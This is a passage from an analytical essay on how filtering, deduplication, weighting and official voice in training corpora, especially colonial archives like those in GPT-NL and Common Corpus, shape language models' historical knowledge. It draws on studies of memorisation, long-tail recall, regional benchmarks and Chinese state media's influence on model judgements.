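Filters can also misjudge Dutch. Van Oort and colleagues warn that their language detector may give dialect a low score, so they checked examples near the cut-off and adjusted the cut-off for each collection. Seventeenth-century spelling could cause the same problem. For the Utrecht archive, whose scans the team transcribed itself, they removed documents with low scores for transcription quality or language. This is a reasonable way to remove gibberish, but the same rule would also remove much of the Dutch archives' poorly transcribed Guyana series.

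Longpre and colleagues tested how filtering training text affects a model by removing different kinds of documents from two English corpora and comparing 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One filter scored documents by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and books. Removing the low-scoring documents made the models better at answering questions, even with less text to learn from, but also made them produce more toxic language. Removing toxic documents instead reduced the toxic language but made the models worse at answering questions.

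This may be partly because well-written text is often offensive. In the Pile, books were the most readable documents and also the most toxic. Many colonial memoirs would fit that description, since their writers were educated and wrote fluently about the supposed inferiority of colonised people. A quality filter would favour such a memoir over a villager's misspelled petition.

These models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained them more on web pages and modern collections than on archives. The effects could be larger or smaller for other text.

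### Toxicity filters and old text

The simplest toxicity filter is a list of banned words. The builders of C4 deleted every page that contained any word on such a list. Desai and colleagues cite a later investigation, which found that the filter left harmful text in the corpus and removed a disproportionate amount of text that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American English. Word lists also make errors on old text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found many uses of "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers, all of them about dogs or other animals.

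A classifier, a small model trained to score text, can take some context into account. But Arnett and colleagues found that a classifier built for web text did badly on public-domain books and newspapers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.99 to a Bible passage about which foods to eat and 0.97 to a French description of a church bell, much of it in capital letters. Archaic language, capital letters, scanning errors and words like "fear" and "army" seemed to raise the score. A developer who used this filter on an archive would lose a lot of harmless text.

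Arnett and colleagues therefore built a classifier for old text called Celadon, which Langlais and colleagues used for Common Corpus. They first scored a small set of passages by hand and used them to write instructions for the language model Llama 3.1. Llama then scored 2 million passages, and the researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. Each passage gets a score from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence, and the total determines what happens to the passage.

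| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no category at 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3 from a single category, or 4 to 6 | Add a content warning written by a language model |
| 7 or more | Have a language model check the text and rewrite it |

The researchers chose lenient thresholds to preserve the material's historical character. They considered overcorrection almost as damaging as leaving toxic text in place.

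Even so, the scoring could favour officials over the people they governed. A district officer's report that calmly describes villagers as lazy and childlike, and hints that a flogging would help, might score 2 for race and 1 for violence, and so stay as it is. A villager's objective, detailed account of the flogging should score 0 for violence. But it could easily score 3 and receive a warning, because Llama and the other language models the researchers tried were very sensitive to any description of violence. An official's report that called the flogging "the restoration of order" would probably score 0 for violence.

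One of the hand-scored passages raises a similar problem. It is a nineteenth-century newspaper item predicting that a Black politician will not get the seat in Congress he is contesting. The item contains a slur, but the annotators had agreed to disregard slurs. They gave it the maximum score of 3 for race because it discusses systems that would keep a Black candidate out of office. By that reasoning, a document can score as racist because it is evidence of racism. Arnett and colleagues' rules would keep the item in the corpus with a warning, but a developer who deleted everything with a 3 would lose it.

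Celadon's accuracy is also hard to judge. After adjustment for the rarity of toxic passages, its scores were 70–75% accurate in each category, but the test used Llama's scores as the correct answers, so it measures how well Celadon imitates Llama. The researchers lacked the resources to have people check Llama's scores beyond the first few passages. More recent models might handle context better than Llama 3.1 did in 2024.

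Of the two treatments, content warnings are closer to archival practice. Archivists who deal with offensive language in colonial records mark or annotate it, often after consulting members of the groups it describes. Arnett and colleagues use a language model to write the explanation, but they keep the original words beside it.

Rewriting is harder to defend for historical records. The language model was meant to remove a passage's toxicity while keeping its style, but when the whole passage was toxic, it rewrote the text to oppose the original view. An official's argument for racial segregation could become an argument against it in the same period prose. Such a rewrite creates false evidence instead of the gap that deletion would leave. A model trained on the result might portray colonial officials as more humane than they were.

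Damaged text carries a similar risk. Langlais and colleagues corrected scanning errors with a language model that usually stays close to the source but can invent wording when a page is in very bad condition.

### Personal names

Privacy filters could widen the gaps in an archive. The GPT-NL software anonymises or removes personal information about people who are not public figures, according to *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025). Lensink's slides describe a plan to find names in the text, keep those of public figures and replace the others. This makes sense for a recent court ruling, but in a colonial file it would keep the governor's name and remove the names of people he ruled, such as Poedak, the enslaved woman freed in Thiberius Domingo's will.

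Van Oort and colleagues list removing personal data as one of the steps for their collections, but they may have made exceptions for old text. A metadata entry from the same project describes personal information in medieval Dutch texts as irrelevant because the texts are so old.

### Duplicates and repetition

Developers delete duplicates partly because models are more likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data. But copies in an archive can show how far an order reached, as when 40 district offices each filed the same circular. A deduplication program would discard 39 of those copies, which an archivist would leave in the records of the offices that filed them.

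Langlais and colleagues found very few duplicates in Common Corpus, which they attribute to libraries avoiding the cost of scanning a book that another library has already scanned. Duplication is more of a problem in GPT-NL's modern official text, because the team removed duplicates within each collection but not between collections. The same government document may appear in the municipal, gazette and disclosed-documents collections, so some official text gets extra weight by accident.

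Developers also repeat sources on purpose. If source i contains nᵢ tokens and the model reads it rᵢ times, its share of the training text is

share(i) = rᵢ · nᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ · nⱼ

where the sum covers every source j. Langlais and colleagues trained their larger model on all of Common Corpus, about 2 trillion tokens, and then on three passes through a filtered subset of about 1 trillion. The model read the subset four times and the rest once. Text that had passed the filters made up half of the corpus but about 80% of what the model read.

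Corpus builders can repeat some sources more than others in training, which has no real equivalent in archives, where a record is either kept or not. A collection can therefore be in the corpus but hardly affect the model, and a list of sources alone would not show this.

### The GPT-NL Public Corpus

The public GPT-NL corpus contains about 36.4 billion Dutch tokens. Van Oort and colleagues wanted a model that could interpret documents its users supplied, rather than one that stored as many facts as possible. Public bodies had plenty of suitable text they were free to share. Five kinds of official text make up 63% of these tokens, and municipal councils alone supply more than a third. The project also licensed, but does not release, about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners. Including them lowers the official share to about 38%.

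| Source | Dutch tokens (billions) | Share of public text | Share with licensed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councils | 14.1 | 38.7% | 23.0% |
| Government announcements | 2.8 | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| Disclosed government documents | 2.6 | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| Court rulings | 2.3 | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Parliament | 1.3 | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| **Total for these five** | **23.1** | **63.4%** | **37.6%** |
| Four archives | 1.7 | 4.7% | 2.8% |

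The official share would be somewhat higher if it included smaller sources such as European Union law and the Belgian official journal, which together add about 1.5 billion tokens. Much of this text is also repetitive. The court collection holds more than 750,000 documents from this century, and many use the same section titles and standard phrases.

The largest source outside government is 6.2 billion tokens of YouTube transcripts, which the team machine-translated into Dutch from English and Spanish. The national library, the KB, supplied another 2.4 billion. It offered the project all its royalty-free digital texts because it wants a public alternative to commercial models. It also cites the careful handling of cultural heritage as a reason for its support.

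Most of the corpus's historical text is in English. Out-of-copyright English books and newspapers account for about 157 billion tokens, more than 90 times as many as the four Dutch archives. If GPT-NL picks up colonial-era attitudes, they could come more from British and American publications than from Dutch records.

### Risk analysis

The GPT-NL team chose and weighted whole collections, so its work resembled archival appraisal more than most filtering does. For each collection, the team first ran a sample through its filters and read examples with different scores. It adjusted the filters, ran them on everything, and removed personal data, harmful language and duplicates. It then assessed the risk that the collection would harm the finished model, considering offensive language, personal information and poor text quality, and could reject the collection at this stage.

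If the team accepted a collection, the risk rating influenced how often the model trained on it. The team repeated some sources to reach its planned amount of training text, and generally repeated high-risk collections less than low-risk ones. Van Oort and colleagues do not give the number of repeats, so the shares in the table describe the corpus and may differ from the shares in training. For example, if the model trained on the four archives once and on all other Dutch text three times, the archives' share would fall from 2.8% to 0.9%.

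This is a cautious way to use a difficult source, and the project publishes its risk ratings so that other developers can make their own choice. But the ratings measure only the risk to the model's output, and an archivist would also consider the records' value as evidence. Colonial records would tend to rate as high-risk on all three measures, because they contain offensive terms, name many individuals and are often hard to transcribe. A valuable series of records could therefore get the same low weight as a worthless one.

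Van Oort and colleagues report that the archival collections contain a lot of harmful content and gave doubtful results on their test for harm and bias. The team kept the collections because they contain a lot of historical context about Dutch culture, but advises others to inspect the text before using it. This is an argument from what Theodore Schellenberg called informational value. It is a good reason to keep the material, although it is based only on what the records offer Dutch users. Any colonial records among them would also be part of the history of Indonesia, Suriname or Guyana.

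### The National Archives portion

The Dutch National Archives supplied 1.1 billion of the corpus's 1.7 billion archival tokens, so whether the corpus contains colonial records depends mainly on which records the archive supplied. The archive holds the papers of the Dutch East India Company and the Ministry of Colonies, along with many records unrelated to colonies. Van Oort and colleagues label its portion only "Dutch archive" and describe the archival text in general as diverse, including books, newspapers and letters from many Dutch writers. GPT-NL's published guide to its metadata lists the National Archives as a contributor but does not identify any record series. Neither source establishes whether any of the 1.1 billion tokens came from colonial records.

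Suitable colonial transcriptions were available. The National Archives of the Netherlands had released its 3 million pages of company papers and notarial deeds, including records of the societies that ran Suriname and Berbice. GLOBALISE's *VOC transcriptions* cover 4.8 million scans of Dutch East India Company papers from 1610 to 1796. Mibudera's *Transcription of NL-HaNA 2.10.01* (2025) contains 1.9 million page files from the Ministry of Colonies, covering 1814 to 1849, and has no copyright restrictions.

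The 3 million pages would come to roughly a billion tokens, close to the size of the National Archives portion. That could easily be a coincidence, especially as the GPT-NL filters would have removed some of the text. Dates would not identify the source either, because the project's metadata puts everything before 1950 into one period. The metadata file has a field for each collection's origin, and an inventory number there would identify the archive, such as 1.04.02 for the East India Company's archive or 2.10.01 for the Ministry of Colonies series.

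## What missing records do to a model's factual picture

If the officer's letter in the 1910 tax file mentions a complaint from the villagers that the file does not contain, a historian can look for the complaint elsewhere or note that it is lost. Pretraining includes no such step and does not mark where documents are missing.

### Why a model does not learn a gap

Pretraining reduces the total penalty over the whole corpus:

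L = − Σ_d Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here d runs over the documents in the corpus and t over the tokens in each document. A document that does not exist adds nothing to the sum. The corpus is the same whether the villagers never wrote down why they refused to pay, or they explained it in a petition that an official burned and no other document mentions. Training would therefore produce the same model in either case.

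If a user asks why the village refused, the model can still produce a fluent answer, because it always has some most probable next token. It draws on the most similar text in its training, which would mostly be officers' explanations of refusals in other places. If those officers blamed agitators or idleness, the model will probably give the same explanation. The answer may be right, since generalising from similar cases often works, but the user cannot tell from the wording whether it comes from a record of this village or from records of similar ones.

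Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, give an example of such a substitution. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet government hid the disaster. When the researchers asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident of that year, one model described a dam breach that never happened. It gave a date (24 August), a river and a death toll in the hundreds, just as an account of a real accident would. The request did not name Kyshtym, and historians have since written a good deal about the disaster, so the model was failing to recall a known event.

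A model can learn about a gap in the records if someone has written about it, as historians have about Operation Legacy. Developers can also use post-training to reward a model for answering "I don't know" when it lacks information. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) found that 44.0% of Meta's Llama-3's answers to questions about AI in different countries stated that it lacked the requested data, and only 11.4% supplied a number or fact. Most of the countries with the highest refusal rates were in Sub-Saharan Africa. Refusing is better than inventing figures, but "I don't have that data" doesn't show whether the model failed to learn a fact or nobody recorded it, which a user would need to know.

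### Recall and repetition

Even when a record is in the training corpus, a model may learn little from it if it appears only once. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

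Rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test the effect directly, the researchers trained a smaller model on C4, deleted every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with only a few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

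Losing a rare record from an archive may therefore make no measurable difference to a model's answers, and adding one may not help. A model could train on every transcribed VOC will and still fail to identify Poedak, because so few of them mention her. Adding more general text is not an obvious remedy. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that facts common in one were nearly always common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Archives at least contain facts that the web lacks, but a developer might have to repeat them many times in the training data before a model could recall them.

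More recent work finds the same pattern in larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. They used the number of published works on a topic, S, as a stand-in for its frequency in training text. For 16 models with known parameter counts P, this formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality:

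quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the fitted values of α and β were 1.48 and 0.46. Increasing the literature on a topic tenfold therefore improves recall about as much as doubling the model's size, since 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.

The weakest models filled gaps with whatever was most common in their training data. Of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science, eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on most topics, and its scores hardly correlated with the amount of literature. But it scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Part of that difference comes from the task, because it is easier to name ten real works when there are a million to choose from. The study is also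 correlational, unlike the retraining experiment on C4. Still, it suggests that as models improve, their remaining gaps are increasingly in the rarest subjects, which would include most of what an archive holds on any one village.

### Historical knowledge by region

If recall depends on how much people have written, models should know less about the history of regions with fewer published sources. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, tested this with Seshat, a databank of scholarly knowledge about more than 600 past societies. Each question asks whether a feature such as writing was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a given society and period. The best model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46.0% overall, compared with 25% for random guessing.

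| Region | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% | 41.5% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% | 43.4% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
| East and Southeast Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% | 39.0% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

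The models scored lowest on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, as the amount of published writing would suggest, but GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o also scored below average on Europe. Scores also fell towards the present. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on the period after 1500 CE, although far more text survives from the later period. Hauser and colleagues suggest that recent societies are more complex and so harder to answer questions about. The regional differences are fairly small, and the volume of text does not explain all of them.

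The benchmark's correct answers come from about 2,700 scholarly works, mostly in English, which themselves depend on the evidence that survived. Like any test of this kind, it can measure how far a model falls short of what historians know, but it cannot detect what historians themselves have missed. For example, it cannot test a model's knowledge of an event if officials destroyed the only records of it.

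These models date from 2024, but later work also finds uneven results. On HiBenchLLM, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), models did worse on non-Anglophone content, including French. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fall sharply when the questions move from Western to global history, or from multiple choice to open answers. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on listing facts from Wikipedia, found the best results on the Americas and Europe and the worst on Africa and Asia, in model families of every size.

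The largest gap in recent tests is in official statistics. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about population and health for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the British and American figures and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66–79% on Britain and the United States but 28–29% on Nigeria. Scores fell further when the questions were in Nigerian languages, and letting the models answer those questions in English hardly helped, so the problem was mostly missing knowledge.

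All of these Nigerian figures are in the public record. One survey report supplied the answers to 81 of the 100 questions, so the test partly measures whether the models had memorised that report. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, a leading model scored 26% on statistics but 96% on culture and 98% on politics. Far more people write about a country's politics than repeat its fertility rate. Models are likely to do even worse on a single report from a colonial department in 1910, since fewer people have quoted it.

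### Audits of answers about contested events

There is less direct evidence on colonial history. Ortu and colleagues assembled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the twentieth century, and wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each. They then asked five mid-sized models about every event in 11 formats, from a plain question to a museum label or a social media post. They used three other models to judge whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

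With neutral questions, the failure rate on this test ranged from 10.6% of answers (Grok-3-mini) to 31.6% (Mistral-7B). Outright endorsement of the revisionist account made up at most 4.2% of any model's failures. Most failed answers softened the event, left out its worst facts or presented both accounts as equally valid. Failures were most common in short and ceremonial formats and least common in fact checks and textbook chapters.

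The results also varied by country. The models failed on 38.4% of answers about Guinea (50 events) and 11.4% of answers about Germany (75 events). Ortu and colleagues suggest that when events are less documented in English, a model has fewer factual sources to counter an official story, which fits the findings on repetition. But they also give other possible explanations, such as stronger international agreement about Nazi crimes, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

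The dataset includes colonial histories, but Ortu and colleagues do not report a separate rate for them. Their example from Guinea, a French colony until 1958, concerns the government that followed independence. Only two of the 500 events fall under the United Kingdom, too few to support conclusions about the British Empire. No professional historians took part, and the models were smaller than today's leading ones. The study is therefore better evidence of how models fail on contested history than of how often they fail on colonial questions.

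Claims that nobody can check are harder to deal with than softened answers, which can be compared with an agreed account. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared the claims with published sources. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of gpt-5-mini's claims and contradicted only 1.2%, but could not settle the other 30.5%. Some of those claims may be true but missing from Wikipedia, and others may be plausible inventions. The project also released roughly 9,000 model-written articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, which historians of the VOC could check against the archive.

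### The Amritsar death toll

Sometimes the record contains more than one answer, but one appears much more often. On 13 April 1919, British Indian Army troops under Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer fired on a crowd in the Jallianwala Bagh, an enclosed ground in Amritsar, Punjab. The official inquiry, under Lord Hunter, counted 379 dead. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, held its own inquiry and put the number at about 1,000.

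Officials arrived at the count of 379 deaths by asking residents, months after the shooting, to report who had died. Some families had reason to keep quiet, because a report would place their relatives at a banned gathering. The official figure therefore leaves out any deaths that such families did not report, but a reader cannot tell this from the number alone.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 documents that give a death toll, of which 80 give only the official figure and 20 give only the Congress figure. (These counts are invented.) If the model assigns probability q to "379" and 1 − q to "1,000", its average penalty is

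−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.8. A chatbot that always gave the most probable answer would say 379 every time. One that chose at random in proportion to the probabilities would say 1,000 in one answer out of five. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes both outcomes as risks of training on conflicting claims, because pretraining typically takes no account of where a claim comes from. In neither case would the user learn that there was a dispute.

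Many of the 80 documents would have copied their number from the Hunter inquiry or from one another. A historian would treat them as one source, but in training each copy adds to the total. Deduplication would not fix this, since a textbook and a newspaper can repeat the same figure in different words.

Now suppose the corpus also contains 100 later works that report both figures and say where each came from.

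| Death toll given | Original documents | With 100 later works |
|---|---|---|
| 379 only | 80% | 40% |
| About 1,000 only | 20% | 10% |
| Both, with their sources | 0% | 50% |

In this example, once there are more than 80 later works, the most probable kind of answer gives both figures. Fewer works would still help, because they would teach the model to connect 379 with the official inquiry and 1,000 with the Congress. A user who asked for the Congress figure could then get it, although a general question would still return 379.

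Real models are less predictable than this. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that answers to disputed historical questions changed with the language and format of the question, and sometimes between identical runs. A question about Amritsar might therefore get different answers in Punjabi and English. Post-training can also make a model more likely to mention disputes. And because Amritsar is one of the most studied events in the history of British India, both figures probably appear many times in current models' training data. The calculation is more worrying for a shooting that only one official report describes, because later historians have no rival inquiry to cite.

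### Scholarship and search

A model can learn about events missing from an archive because general corpora contain a great deal of text that corrects official records. Historians compare conflicting accounts, journalists interview survivors, and court cases produce testimony. The Kenyans who sued the British government over their detention could describe what happened to them whether or not the files survived. A model trained on this material as well as the colonial record may give a fuller account of the detentions than the officials did.

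Search can also supply facts that a model has not memorised. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs from a simple search of Wikipedia, accuracy rose for both common and rare facts, but most for the rare ones. Today's chatbots can search far more than Wikipedia, and could look up a Nigerian fertility rate or the findings of the Congress inquiry.

Search works less well when the sources conflict. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a review of research on this problem, reports that models readily accept a retrieved document when it is the only evidence. When they receive evidence on both sides, their answers tend to follow what they learned in training. A model that had learned the Amritsar figure of 379 might therefore still give it when its search results include both figures.

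Search cannot find most archival files because they are not online, including the one in FCO 141 on the disposal of classified colonial papers. Other knowledge was never written down. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* notes that many Indigenous traditions are passed on by word of mouth, so a language model has no access to them. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin fellow at Queen's University in Canada, told Axios that communities also deliberately keep some knowledge private, so its absence from a model is not always a fault to correct.

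If officials destroyed the only file on an event and no witness left an account, neither scholarship nor search can recover what happened. After Operation Legacy, historians often cannot say what was in the burned files. The most accurate answer to a question about such an event might be that the colonial administration destroyed many of its papers and the truth is unknown. To give that answer, a model would have to connect a question about one district with a historian's account of file-burning across the whole colony. The model would be more likely to answer from a surviving official report on a neighboring district, because that report would usually resemble the question more closely.

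## How official voice affects a model's judgements

An official report can mislead even when every fact in it is correct, because an official chose the words. For example, "police burned eleven huts" and "order was restored" can describe the same event. The best evidence that a model learns officials' judgements along with their words comes from a modern state's writing.

### Features of institutional voice

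In March 1959 guards at Hola, a detention camp in Kenya, beat eleven prisoners to death. In its first statement, the colonial government said the men had died "after they had drunk water from a water cart". It did not mention the guards' role, so a reader would have thought the water killed them.

Officials more often use the passive to hide who acted. In 1942 US Army notices on the West Coast announced that "all persons of Japanese ancestry, both alien and non-alien, will be evacuated". The sentence does not mention the soldiers who would enforce the order. It also refers to American citizens by an administrative category, "non-alien", which makes removing them from their homes sound like paperwork rather than something a government should have to justify.

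A category can also settle a question before anyone has looked at the evidence. The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 let the authorities in British India list any group they believed to be "addicted to the systematic commission of non-bailable offences". Officials could then register the group's members, including people no court had convicted. Later reports could refer to "a criminal tribe" as a matter of fact. A model trained on those reports would encounter the phrase far more often than any evidence that the label was justified.

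Euphemism gives an act a milder name. The Dutch government called its military offensives in Indonesia in 1947 and 1948 "police actions". Chinese officials speak of creating a "clean and correct atmosphere in cyberspace", a phrase from the headline of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central* (2025). CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the report, describes its subject more directly as control over online discourse.

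Officials also repeat stock phrases. British laws for territories from Canada to East Africa gave the authorities power to legislate for "peace, order and good government". Lawyers reuse the phrase because its meaning is settled, but it also presents whatever laws follow as good government. Stock phrases are probably the easiest part of official writing for a model to learn, because the words come in the same order every time.

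Whether a model carries these habits into its own answers depends partly on what else it has read.

### A weighted average of sources

One simple way to think about this is to treat a model's answer as an average of what different kinds of source would say:

p(a | q) ≈ Σₖ wₖ(q) · pₖ(a | q)

Here q is the user's question, a is a possible answer, and k is a kind of source, such as officials' reports, historians' books or newspapers. The term pₖ(a | q) is the probability that a source of kind k would give that answer. The weight wₖ(q) measures how strongly the question calls up that kind of source, and the weights add up to 1. In the Amritsar example, each kind of source gave a single death toll, and the weights were 0.8 and 0.2.

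The weights themselves depend on two things:

wₖ(q) = sₖ · pₖ(q) / Σⱼ sⱼ · pⱼ(q)

Here sₖ is the share of the training text that comes from sources of kind k, counting repeats, and pₖ(q) is the probability that such a source would contain words like those in the question. The sum in the denominator runs over all kinds of source. A kind of source can therefore dominate an answer because it makes up much of the training text or because the question resembles it.

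Suppose that officials wrote 5% of the text about hut taxes and historians wrote the rest. Officials blame outside agitators for 90% of refusals, and historians blame them for 20%. One user asks about a refusal in words that both groups use equally often. Another uses words that are 20 times as common in officials' reports. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Question | Officials' weight | Answers that blame agitators |
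|---|---|---|
| "Why did the villagers refuse to pay hut tax?" | 5% | 24% |
| "What caused the native unrest over hut tax?" | 51% | 56% |

Using the official wording in a question more than doubles the share of answers that blame agitators, even though the training text is the same. A student who copied "native unrest" from a colonial report into a question would be more likely to get the report's explanation.

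If a model reproduced its training text perfectly, the formula would follow from the ordinary rules of probability. Real models only approximate it, because they generalise across sources and tend to retain text from late in training better than earlier text. Post-training also moves their answers towards the style of a careful reference work, which lowers the weight of a district officer's prose, and source labels might change the weights further. Nobody can read these weights directly from a commercial model, but researchers can test two of the formula's predictions. Answers should move towards official judgements when a model trains on more official text, and when the topic or language of a question is closer to that text.

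### Chinese state media in web text

Waight, Yang and colleagues tested both ideas in six studies, though without this formula, in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026). They studied news, mostly from China, so their results apply to archives only by analogy. Still, the news resembles the archives in one important way, because states wrote both for their own purposes and in their own phrases.

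The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first has about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that follow scripts from the central government. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of the earlier research by the Stanford centre SCCEI, newspapers carry these articles on orders that usually come through the Communist Party's Publicity Department. Researchers used more than 1,000 leaked directives to help identify the articles. The second collection has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

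In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text. They counted a web document as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of one of the articles. Two research assistants checked a sample, and each judged that at least 85% of the pairs involved copying, even for pairs just above the cut-off. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

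Matches were much more common in documents about politics. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. For those that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, and was highest for plenums, the meetings of the Party's Central Committee. The formula would give state-coordinated text nearly 15 times its usual weight for a question about a plenum. This estimate is rough because many matching documents share only a passage with an official article.

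Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known Chinese government or news sites. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a fiction site. Official phrases had spread across the Chinese internet, so a developer who excluded government websites would remove only a small part of the matching documents.

### Memorised phrases

The companies behind commercial models do not publish their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media, and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of edits needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of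 the number of characters.

The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. For example, a model exactly completed a phrase calling on readers to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses, strengthen the Four Confidences, and achieve the Two Upholds". These are slogans about loyalty to the Party and its leader.

The study by Waight and colleagues is good evidence that the models had trained on official phrases. Repetition of these phrases is a more likely explanation for the models' completions than a lack of other possible endings. In a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, many of which came from website notices.

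The blogger yaqil argues in *The Register That Trained the Chatbots* that a model inherits a strong sense of what authoritative Chinese speech sounds like. That sense is weaker evidence about the model's judgements than about its style, because a model could have it and still describe China critically, much as a historian can recite a slogan without believing it. To find out whether official text changes a model's opinions, researchers had to train one on it.

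### Training on scripted and unscripted news

For the third study, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news, which follows text from the central government
- unscripted news from newspapers that the state also controls, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
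- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing documents that resembled state-coordinated media

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They gave all the copies the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions. Each copy then answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from the original Llama model, which had received only the post-training, and chose the answer that reflected more positively on China's leaders, institutions or political system.

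After 6,400 scripted examples, the new model's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. All three sets of documents made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The final models gave quite different answers when asked whether China is an autocracy.

| Further training | Answer, in summary |
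|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government concentrates power |
| General web text | Yes, under Communist Party leadership |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a "hybrid" political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country that reflects "people's democracy" |

The amount of text was tiny. The 6,400 examples, each at most 512 tokens long, come to at most about 3.3 million tokens, compared with the 2 trillion on which Meta originally trained Llama 2. But the model was trained on the scripted news last, which probably exaggerated its influence. The researchers advise caution about the result for that reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their article for general readers in Good Authority. The model had also been trained on little other Chinese text, so even a small addition could dominate its answers in Chinese.

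A repeat with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial developers do far more post-training than this, in many languages, which could reduce the effect further.

### Separating voice from topic

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful part of Waight and colleagues' study for understanding official voice. Both sets of articles covered the same broad topics in the same years and came from newspapers under the same state control, so the remaining difference is largely that the central government supplied the text of the scripted articles. If the study had compared scripted news only with general web text, the difference might have come from the subject, because a model that reads about economic growth and party congresses could become more favourable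 to the government whoever wrote the articles.

Two matched articles could describe different events, because the topics were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics". The researchers also dropped about 13% of the scripted articles, mostly because those articles lacked a suitable unscripted match. Some of them may have covered subjects that only the government wrote about.

Scripted articles differ from unscripted news in what they claim as well as how they are worded. An article that calls China a people's democracy contains both an opinion and a stock phrase, and the model learned from both at once. On the question about autocracy, unscripted news was enough to change the answer from yes to no, and scripted news added the Party's own vocabulary. The experiment therefore shows that text from the central government changes a model's judgements more than other state-controlled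 news on similar topics. It doesn't show that passives or euphemisms would have this effect on their own. To test that, researchers would need to train one model on documents in official language and another on plain-language versions with the same facts.

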